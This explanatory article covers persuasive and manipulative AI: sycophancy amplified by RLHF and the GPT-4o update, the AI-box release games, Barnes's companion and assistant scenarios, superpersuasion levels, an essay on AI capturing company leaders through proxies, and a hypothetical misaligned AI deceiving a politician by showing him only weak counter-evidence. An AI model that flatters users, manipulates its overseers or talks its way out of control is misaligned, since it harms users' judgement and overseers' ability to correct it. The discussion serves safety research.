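# Persuasive, human-like AI and its influence on developers and users

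## What persuasion, manipulation and charm mean when the speaker is an AI

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people believe or do by communicating with them. The usual example is the chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. People ask chatbots for facts, help with work, personal advice and company. A system that holds so many conversations has many chances to influence people, even if nobody built it to do so. Researchers want to know how strong the influence is, whether it grows when the system seems human, and whether knowing about it protects people. The same questions apply to developers, because they talk to the systems too.

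A chatbot runs on a large language model, software that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. An agent is the same kind of model with tool access, meaning permission to act through other software such as a browser, an email account or a code repository. An agent can therefore send an email instead of just suggesting that someone send it. Training or running a model takes compute, or processing power. Developers, meaning the staff and leaders of the companies that train the models, decide how much compute a model gets, which tools it may use and who may talk to it.

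### How approval shapes a model's manner

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. It gets its tone and polite habits in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape its behaviour with examples and feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Staff first train the model on a broad set of good answers, some written by people and some by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a scoring system rates its answers, and the software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

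People often like agreement, which is how sycophancy gets in. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people instead of telling them what is true. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mechanism mathematically (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Human raters compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score, r. In the standard version, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

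P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training then shifts the model towards high-scoring answers:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β is how hard the training pushes, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Consider an example with invented numbers. A user says something false, and before this stage the model went along with it in 30% of its answers and corrected it in the rest. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 73 times out of 100, which corresponds to a score one point higher. With β at 1, the agreeable answers gain weight by a factor of about 2.7, and the model now agrees 54% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 76% of the time. Nobody asked for flattery, but training amplified the raters' preference for it. The effect is largest where the model was already inconsistent. A model that went along with the falsehood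 in only 1% of its answers would still do so in under 3% at β = 1. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in the reward were common and that they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tried.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

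Approval does not explain everything, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the raw text predictor to the finished release. Each one answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Even the raw models shifted towards the suggested answer, and they shifted further when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source, so they learned this habit from their training text. But when a follow-up message objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), the raw models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than the raw model it came from. These were small models answering quiz questions, and the pattern may differ in the largest commercial systems.

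### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. It includes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which misleads people or gets around their judgement. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses the broad term because a person or an AI instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix the two. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) also counts reinforcing a belief as persuasion. Sycophancy can therefore be persuasive even though the model adopts the user's view, because the user may leave more certain of it.

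Philosophers have tried to define manipulation more exactly, with little success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews the main attempts. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but a teenager can manipulate a parent by openly nagging for a new phone. Others define it as trickery, but a manipulative charm offensive need not involve a trick. Defining it as pressure short of coercion covers nagging but not trickery. Counting every non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds the case of testimony, where people take one another's word without consciously reasoning about it, which is hardly manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that there is only a continuum, with clear cases at either end and no sharp border between them.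 The rough definition above will do for most purposes. It covers trickery under "misleading" and nagging under "getting around their judgement", since a parent who buys the phone for some peace may still think it a bad idea.

Definitions written for people also tend to mention intention, and researchers disagree about whether a language model has any. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) leaves intent out of its definition. Jones and Bergen describe another approach, which is to ask where the behaviour came from. A model may have picked up persuasive patterns from its training text, its training may have rewarded them directly, or a user may have asked for them.

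The hard case for any definition is a true but one-sided selection of facts. For example, a university's chatbot might truthfully tell an applicant that most graduates find work within six months and that classes are small, but leave out that fees will rise by a third next year. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) classes this as paltering, the use of technically true statements that mislead by omitting key context. *Truth and Deception* (2026) notes that consumer-protection law also recognises that omission or selective emphasis can mislead without any false statement. Jones and Bergen are less sure, and use the selective use of facts as their example of where there may be no bright line.

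Every speaker has to select facts and put one of them first, but that does not excuse a chatbot that does so to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public discourse, has a more usable test, which compares the interpretation that a message encourages with the one that the evidence and context warrant. The applicant comes away thinking that she can afford the course, and the full facts may not support that. It also matters whether she knew that the chatbot was selling places for the admissions office, because she would then probably have looked for the catch. The same words can be ordinary advocacy when they come from a declared advocate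 but manipulation when the speaker passes for an impartial adviser.

Omission may not be the usual method. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios, each with six stipulated facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment, without being told to slant anything. The goal hardly changed which facts appeared, but favourable facts came earlier and the wording became more favourable, as when an $8,900 maximum becomes "just $8,900". Someone who checked only whether the facts were present would pass most of these summaries. The scores measure only the text, not how far it would change a reader's opinion.

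Whether influence is fair is also separate from whether it does harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded, by good reasons, to feed a child a nutritious meal and does not know that the child is allergic to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, therefore distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts a person's reasoning. Outcome harm depends on what the person then believes or does.

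### Four routes of influence

An AI can influence someone through argument, pressure, or the person's attachment or deference to it. These differ in what they require from the person and in whether the AI has to seem human.

Argument works through the content of what the AI tells people. For example, a man asks a chatbot whether to repair his old boiler. The chatbot lists the running costs, and he compares them and buys a new one. A leaflet with the same figures would have worked too, so argument does not need human-likeness, meaning the features that lead people to treat an AI as a person, such as a voice, warmth, a name or talk of feelings. Argument isn't always fair, as the university chatbot shows.

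Attachment needs, or nearly needs, the AI to seem human. It is an emotional bond that makes losing the AI painful and makes the person care about what it seems to want. People also grow fond of old cars, but they don't wonder what the car wants from them. A woman who has chatted with the same companion app every evening for a year might keep paying after she stops enjoying it, because cancelling would feel like abandoning someone.

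Deference means accepting an AI's advice without checking because it has usually been right. For example, a programmer might approve a coding assistant's fifty-first change without reading it because the first fifty were fine. Drivers treat satellite navigation in much the same way, so a system doesn't have to seem human for people to defer to it. Deference is often sensible, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of having help, but someone who doesn't check will accept a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Manipulation can also produce deference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of everyday manipulative tactics includes making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's.

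Pressure makes refusal unpleasant but not impossible. Some kinds of pressure don't depend on human-likeness. For example, a student may open a language-learning app after its fourth reminder of the evening just to make the reminders stop. But if a chatbot prompted to raise funds tries to make a user feel guilty by saying it will feel let down unless he donates, this works only if he half believes, at least for a moment, that it can feel let down.

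In real conversations the routes overlap. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides the field differently, into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, but also notes that a system may use the rapport it has built with someone to persuade them more effectively. Charisma, the power to win trust and loyalty through manner and personality rather than the strength of arguments, encourages attachment and deference. Charm alone is not manipulation. It becomes a problem when people treat a pleasant manner as evidence that the advice is good, because training can make a system pleasant without making it accurate.

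Warning people not to see a chatbot as a person may do little good. An article from the University of Sydney calls chatbots "anthropomorphic agents" and predicts that such warnings will fail because the systems really do display human-like qualities. Human-likeness may also help forms of persuasion that don't depend on it. A friendly voice, for example, might make a weak argument sound better, though only experiments can settle whether it does. Superpersuasion, a word common in discussions of future AI, means persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans, whatever form the persuasion takes.

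### Developers and users as audiences

Developers talk to a model before the public does. OpenAI says that its internal experts "spend significant time interacting with each new model before launch", in sessions that staff informally call vibe checks. Developers may also be proud of the model, as people tend to be of their long-term work, and that pride could make them more likely to believe a flattering account of its progress.

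Developers differ from ordinary users most in the decisions they make. They choose how to train the model, what permissions to give it, when to release it, and when to retire it in favour of a newer one. An ordinary user persuaded by a chatbot may change their vote or lose some money, while a developer might give it access to an email account or delay its retirement. Gausen describes influence over people as a weak link in other AI risks, such as loss of control and the exfiltration of weights (copying out the numbers that make up a model).

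A single user has no such power, but large numbers of users can put pressure on developers by leaving ratings, complaining and cancelling subscriptions. Users' approval can also sway a launch, as it did with the GPT-4o update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said beforehand that the model "felt" slightly off, even after long contact with it. The company went ahead because the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Most of those users probably didn't know they were influencing the decision.

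### How researchers measure the effect

Most experiments on persuasion report an effect in percentage points, which is the difference in average attitude, on a 0–100 scale, between people an AI tried to persuade and a comparison group. Suppose 200 people rate their support for charging drivers to enter a city centre, from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly for). Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge. The other half talk to the same chatbot about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates their support again.

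| Topic of the chat | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Cooking | 50 | 53 | +3 |

The effect is 58 minus 53, or 5 percentage points. The cooking group is needed to separate these 5 points from the other 3 points of the rise, which came from something else, perhaps people reconsidering when they saw the question again. The effect is an average change, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or one person in ten may have moved by 50 points while the rest stayed where they were.

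The choice of comparison group can substantially change the measured effect. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and their comparison group read one-sided information cards. Their figures therefore measure the effect of talking with the AI beyond that of one-sided reading. The same chatbot would probably have looked more persuasive against a comparison group given an unrelated topic such as cooking. Because people risk nothing by moving a slider to report an opinion, the researchers also asked participants to act on their final opinion, first by agreeing to something in principle and then by committing money.

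## Arguments and thought experiments on how far an AI could talk people round

People were arguing about what a machine could talk someone into long before chatbots were good enough to test. The oldest version of the argument concerns an AI in a box, a computer whose only link to the outside world is a text channel to the people in charge of it. Those people can let it out, for instance by connecting it to the internet.

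### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, kept meeting people who thought confining an AI to a box would be safe because they could always refuse to release it. He proposed testing this with a game. Yudkowsky would play the AI and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay them $10.

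Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules after the second game, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both games. The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the story, but he can't offer or threaten anything real. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but he may resist however he likes, including by stepping out of character, and he decides any dispute about the rules. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree.

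The first two gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out, in games he announced on a mailing list as *AI-Box Experiments*. Nathan Russell gave up $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean gave up $20 that July. Other people then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he played three of these games, won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked what losing brought out in him.

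Other people have also played the AI. Justin Corwin played 26 games and won many but not all, according to *AI boxing containment*, a page on the LessWrong wiki. A player known online as Tuxedage won once, then lost two games in a row against the opponents who had bid the most money to play. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent defeat of a gatekeeper who had no money at stake.

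Money therefore seems to affect the outcome. The gatekeeper who lost the first of Yudkowsky's expensive games later said he had tried to be indifferent to the stakes because he was curious about the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real motive, outside the game, for winning. Players disagree about whether money makes the game more realistic. It may make a gatekeeper take the job as seriously as a real guard would, but it also gives him a reason to refuse even when he thinks that releasing the AI would be right within the story. A real guard who had come to think release was right would have no such reason to refuse.

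The games do show that being unable to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that there isn't one. Yudkowsky (2002) told a critic on the mailing list that he was answering people who couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to change their minds. Some of them changed their minds within hours, even though a human was playing the AI.

Yudkowsky's five games are too few to show how often such arguments succeed. His three wins fit any underlying success rate from about 15% to 95%, even before allowing for the way he and his opponents chose each other. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Hal Finney (2002), a fellow member of the mailing list, admired the wins but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested interviewing them in public beforehand so that others could judge.

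Publishing the conversations would have helped more, but Yudkowsky (2002) refused because he thought readers would tell themselves that they wouldn't have been persuaded. He was probably right about that. However, the secrecy stops anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would apply to a real AI. A gatekeeper in a game knows that nothing dangerous will come out, whatever he types, and the rules forbid him to consult anyone. On the other hand, a real AI might have months instead of two hours, and it might be far more capable than Yudkowsky.

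A low success rate could still be a problem. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. This is a reason to make attempts rare and add other safeguards. The gatekeeper who had been indifferent to the money still favoured boxing afterwards.

### Barnes's avatar, companion and assistant

Nobody keeps today's chatbots in a box of this kind, and most people who talk to one are not deciding whether to let it out. The AI researcher Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, therefore asked what persuasive AI would look like as a product. She defined three systems by the effect each would have on roughly half of its users.

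Her most demanding definition, "highly competent persuasion", requires about a 50% chance that someone who talks to a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like will come away trusting it more than their other sources of information, and will still prefer it to those sources over the next few days. The person is from a modern industrialised society and is told in advance that they will be talking to an AI with a simulated face and body, that it can produce realistic fake videos and images, and that it may lie or try to manipulate them.

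The companion bot has a personality made for one user, who may talk to it freely. After some months, there is again about a 50% chance that the user has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue. It affects the user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever runs the bot chooses those opinions.

The assistant bot persuades users by getting them to defer to it. It is reliable on everyday matters, where users can check its answers, so about half of them would also consult it on questions where they can't, expecting it to know better than their friends. They would let it filter their information, for instance by reading its summary of the news instead of the news itself, and would find it hard to switch to another product.

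Barnes gave highly competent persuasion a 15% chance, and the companion and the assistant 30% each, of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. She chose that cut-off because persuasion would be only one of many things to worry about once AI could make such plans. The estimates assume about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in AI, and she called them "very made-up".

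Barnes's main reason for doubt is evolutionary. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and resisting manipulation, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change someone's mind about anything important. The record of deliberate attempts fits this. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, achieved little. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The propaganda studies she found typically put its effect at one or two percentage points of the vote, although the exposure was often only minutes of television a week.

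The evolutionary argument is sound, but it applies only to brief contact with someone we have no reason to trust. We didn't evolve to ignore our partners and friends, who probably influence us much more. Human persuaders can't spend every evening with every voter, but an AI companion or assistant could. The argument therefore counts most against the charismatic avatar, which has to overcome a warning, and least against the companion and the assistant, which earn trust over months. This broadly fits Barnes's probabilities.

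She also thought persuasion would be easy to train. A company could pay people $20 an hour to chat with a system and then report their opinions, and $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations. Correct explanation is harder to train, because someone has to know whether the explanation was right. But the opinions people report straight after a chat may not reflect what they believe, let alone what they will act on a month later.

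### Levels of superpersuasion

People who disagree about superpersuasion often have different feats in mind. A 2026 scale sorts these feats into five levels, with the fourth split in two.

| Level | What the AI could do | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Convince people of some things, such as a well-supported idea it is explaining, but less well than a friend or a good salesman | Chatbots already do this | People know it is a program and can close the laptop |
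| 2. Ordinary human | Do as well as someone close who really wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealership | Most people put little time into becoming persuasive, while a model trains on everything | People often persuade by giving something in return, and a program has no money or status to give |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Get someone to devote their life to a new cause | A few humans have done it, and an AI could earn authority by advising people well | Such leaders may owe more to their circumstances than to their skill |
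| 4a. Charismatic leader to millions | Do the same with very many people at once, with a message for each | Copies of one model can hold separate conversations towards one goal | It needs access to all those people, and tailoring may add little to what advertisers do with broad groups |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands | People do sometimes act out of character, and an AI might find the pattern behind it | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject, and may only be people playing along |
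| 5. Total control | Make anyone do anything that a body can do | Every action has some brain state behind it, and scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons | The scientists needed physical access to the brain, and a seizure is much cruder than a chosen action |

Levels 1 and 2 are now largely undisputed, since AI systems have out-persuaded human experts in some experiments. The disagreement starts at level 3, and superpersuasion in the strict sense begins at level 4.

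Greater intelligence helps less when few actions are available. A chess program far stronger than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it may use only half its pieces. An AI that can only send text has a similar handicap, because even the best message it could send may not work. It also learns about a person only from what they type. Two people might give identical answers to a chatbot for quite different reasons, so a message that persuades one may not persuade the other. Similarly, two computers can show the same picture while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack designed for one will usually fail on the other.

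The economist Bryan Caplan makes the objection more bluntly. He is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." He is probably right, and his example counts heavily against level 5. It matters less for level 3, because people who join a cult or give up their old lives for a cause have usually had months of contact with it, often among others who already believe. The first gatekeepers were also certain that they could not be persuaded, and they gave in, although what they gave up was much smaller.

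Another objection compares the box with a prison. Prisoners are roughly as clever as their guards and have years to work on them, and security is rarely perfect, yet very few talk their way out. This suggests that human-level persuasion seldom defeats people who are determined to keep someone confined, and it is better evidence than a chat game in which both players know there is no AI. The comparison is reassuring about a sealed box, but much less so about a product. A prison can do its job even if the prisoners do nothing, whereas a company builds an AI in order to use it, so its staff read what it writes and ask for its advice. They will probably want to give it more access eventually, and then the AI only has to give them good reasons for something they already want to do.

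History doesn't settle how far level 3 depends on skill. Rasputin, a mystic often used as an example of charisma, gained great influence over Russia's last tsar and his wife, but they were isolated and desperate, and believed he could heal their sick son. Other people at court saw what was happening and murdered him. If most charismatic leaders needed followers this vulnerable, an AI with the same skill would often fail too. But the AI could try to persuade far more people than any one leader could, including some as desperate as the tsarina.

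### Whether the leaders of AI companies are the weak point

An AI might not need to reach level 4 if it only had to persuade a few well-placed people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the leaders of AI companies are the obvious choice. Its argument has five premises:

1. Individual humans have taken control of whole countries, so persuasive skill at or near the human level can be enough to gain enormous power.
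2. They didn't succeed by luck alone, so an AI could do the same by backing a human proxy, or several at once.
3. Existing chatbots already lead some adults to act against their own interests, and more capable ones will affect more people.
4. The leaders of AI companies are the first people such an AI would target, and they are unusually easy to persuade.
5. Controlling one of these companies would give the AI huge power, because its models write code that runs nearly everywhere and talk to almost a billion people.

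These arguments assume an AI that wants power and can pursue it consistently. One commenter finds the behaviour of current language models too incoherent for that, and the essay is about a future superintelligence. The premises are still worth testing separately because several would matter even with a less ambitious AI.

The first premise is true, since Lenin and Hitler did take power. The second is harder to establish from their example. The essay argues that an open hunger for power must have helped dictators, because it is common among them but rare in the population. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't show how much it helped. If ambition raised a person's chance of becoming dictator from one in a billion to one in 100,000, nearly all dictators would be ambitious, but an ambitious person would still almost certainly fail. The essay accepts that most would-be dictators fail, but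 answers that an AI could back many proxies and drop the ones who make no progress. But any of these proxies might talk. The essay opens with a friend's objection that societies, unlike software, notice strange events and push back, and using more proxies gives them more to notice.

For its third premise the essay relies on "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases in which people develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. It accepts that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average. Barnes had raised another difficulty in 2021. People can hold a false belief against overwhelming evidence, as some do after brain damage, but it seems much harder to choose a particular false belief and make someone hold it. A man who comes to believe that he has revolutionised physics, perhaps with a chatbot's encouragement, has been harmed, but his delusion doesn't make him act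 on anyone else's behalf. Barnes wondered whether beliefs about whom to trust might be easier to plant, since cults seem to manage it.

The essay gives two reasons for thinking that AI leaders are easy targets. They have their jobs partly because they expect AI to turn out well, and like everyone else they are biased towards things they helped to make. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't show that AI leaders are gullible in general. Such a leader would probably be too quick to believe that his company's own model is safe and well-meaning, but he wouldn't necessarily believe this about a rival's model, or obey his own. The essay argues, in effect, that the narrow belief would be enough, because an AI would mostly have to convince Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that it was benevolent in order to win him over. It also says that Sam Altman of OpenAI has publicly shown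 interest in handing over to an AI chief executive. The rest is the writer's impression of the two men's characters, with no comparison between AI leaders and anyone else. AI leaders may even be harder to persuade than most people, since they have heard this warning many times and employ staff to look for faults in their models.

The only observation in the comments about susceptibility suggests the opposite, and it concerns engineers more than executives. A commenter who imagines an AI recruiting young technical people notes that they seem surprisingly resistant to attachment. Most of the people he had seen declaring love for a chatbot were older, and about four-fifths were women. He suggests that young men may dislike the usual chatbot style, in which case a different style could win them over, or that people who know how the models work may find them less mysterious. This is one person's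 impression of what others post online, so it can't settle the matter.

The fifth premise is that controlling a chief executive means controlling the company. But hiding spyware in a product would take engineers to write it and reviewers to miss it, and any of them could go to the press. A chief executive has more freedom over decisions that are already his to make, such as when to release a model or how long to test it. Modestly biasing those decisions would not require a conspiracy, and people might never recognise the bias as the AI's influence.

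The commenter who described the young engineers gives a scenario that doesn't involve the chief executive. A likeable AI, which need not be especially clever, brings together several talented people who would not otherwise have worked together. They begin helping it, perhaps without being asked, by improving its abilities or discrediting its critics. The AI doesn't need a plan. This is more believable than the capture of a chief executive because it requires less of the AI, but it depends on the kind of people he thinks are resistant.

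Other commenters question the timing. One repeats the evolutionary argument that the human mind is highly adapted to persuasion and hardly at all to mathematics, so superhuman mathematics should arrive long before superhuman persuasion. He then doubts his own conclusion, because language models already write good arguments for the US Supreme Court and good comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Someone replies that people go to that forum expecting reasoned debate, and that well-researched argument is a different skill from raw persuasion. Another commenter asks what an AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. Someone answers that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe, hurry them into building robots, and then take over. If so, people would have an interval in which they could still change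 their minds.

### Competence instead of charm

In all of these scenarios, the AI tries to persuade people, as a salesman does. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that this picture is wrong because people will simply defer to a highly capable AI. (A misaligned AI is one with goals that its developers didn't intend.)

The main example is a busy politician whose AI tells him that his longtime adviser is secretly working against him. The claim is false, but the AI has been right about many other surprising things. He once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. He asks for the evidence against the claim, and the AI shows him the weakest it can find. A think-tank report and some letters from voters seem to confirm the story, but they come from the same AI. He has no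 more reason to doubt this claim than the AI's earlier ones, so he never really checks it.

A politician who distrusts the AI and checks everything it says also works more slowly than a rival who doesn't, so competition favours politicians who trust it. The same is true of companies.

A long record of good advice does not necessarily make a lie less likely. Suppose a minister believes there is a 1 in 20 chance that her AI would deceive her on one particular subject. It then answers 200 questions on other subjects correctly. An AI that lies only on that one subject would have given the same correct answers as an honest one, so her estimate should stay at 1 in 20. The 200 answers are good evidence of competence, but she could easily mistake them for evidence of honesty.

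People already act on AI output without checking it. One commenter mentions a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match. Part of their evidence was an AI's fabricated account of an earlier visit by the team to Britain. The AI didn't have to win the police over, and it was presumably not trying to get anyone banned. But the fabrication was discovered, and the police chief resigned. The argument from deference requires errors to stay hidden, so it also assumes that the AI filters what people see and that other AIs don't expose it. Competing systems might expose it, but they could also collude, or the politician might attribute their disagreement to an ordinary mistake.

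Another commenter objects that politicians have always had biased technical advisers, who exaggerate the threats in their own field, for example. Such advisers have real influence, but nobody calls them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. He expects AI advisers to cause similar trouble unless events become too fast and complicated for leaders to follow. The essay's author replies that a human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do the important thinking themselves. An AI could advise every decision-maker at once and also summarise the documents they would use to check its advice. This difference is real, but it depends on how much of the checking people hand over and how capable the AI is. The author has in mind systems that outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely and speed up AI research a hundredfold.

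By the end of the exchange the commenter accepts that the temptation to defer to such systems would be strong. He still thinks it odd to call this persuasion, since it hardly depends on how persuasive the AI is. It is persuasion in the broad sense, and since the claim is false, it is also manipulation. But his objection matters for testing. The politician believes the model because of advice it gave him months earlier, so an experiment that measures how well a model argues with strangers would miss this danger.

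## Experiments on how well AI changes minds

The most demanding test so far of how well AI argues with strangers compared it with people who persuade others professionally or in competitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI or human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

### AI against expert persuaders

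In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each participant to chat with an AI or a human who argued for one side of the proposal, or, for comparison, with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to argue from information. They were more persuasive than all four groups of human persuaders.

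| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Members of an online research panel | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competitors from the world debating championships | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Staff of a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations behind them | 5.9 |

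The experts had time to prepare and good reason to try hard. The debaters researched their issues in advance, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

People who talked to a debater ended up 8.3 points closer to the debater's side than the comparison group did. AI's effect was 4.6 points larger, or about 12.9 points, so the debaters achieved roughly two-thirds of AI's effect. If the comparison group finished at 40 on the scale, the debaters' partners would have finished at about 48 and the AI's at about 53, just past the midpoint. The 4.6-point gap uses AI's pooled results from all three experiments. In the experiment that included both these debaters and AI, the gap was 6.0 points.

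The AI's lead appeared in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, and in people's first session as well as later ones. No individual human did better than the AI average. A few gullible participants or poor human persuaders therefore can't explain the lead. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions rather than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

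In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) staged 100 debates between 20 experienced debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model from 2024. The result was close to a draw, with the model winning 51.2% of the debates. The judges saw both sides argue, while participants in the larger experiments heard from only one, so the difference in results could reflect the format as much as any progress in the models.

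Beating champion debaters in a text chat also falls short of superpersuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes professional skill from peak human skill, such as Bill Clinton's when discussing politics in person. The debaters had to type every message from scratch because the chat software blocked pasting and didn't let them write while they waited for a reply. They also couldn't use their voice, face or reputation.

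### Why AI did better

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took 95 seconds. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore restricted the AI in some conversations to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one.

In the same experiment, 43 debaters received a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the unrestricted AI, but they matched the slowed one.

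The researchers think the difference comes from the number of claims that someone could look up. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed people's minds. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over humans.

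Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. People who talked to the slowed AI rated it about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 7 points lower for how understood they felt. It persuaded them less even though they rated it 7.5 points more human.

The explanation is still uncertain. The slowed AI was both briefer and slower, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more, and the long waits may have bored people. Nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. If claims are the cause, each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. That would be the most worrying possibility, because the AI would be bypassing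 their judgement.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already found signs that information was the main factor in persuasion. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, they compared the effects of several changes.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
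|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same AI | +2.9 to +3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | +1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 |

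Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training made more of a difference. The researchers estimated that each tenfold increase in a model's training compute adds about 1.59 points of persuasion. At that rate, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain the 3.5 points that separated the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. They attribute that gap to post-training, which OpenAI doesn't describe in enough detail for outsiders to tell what made the difference.

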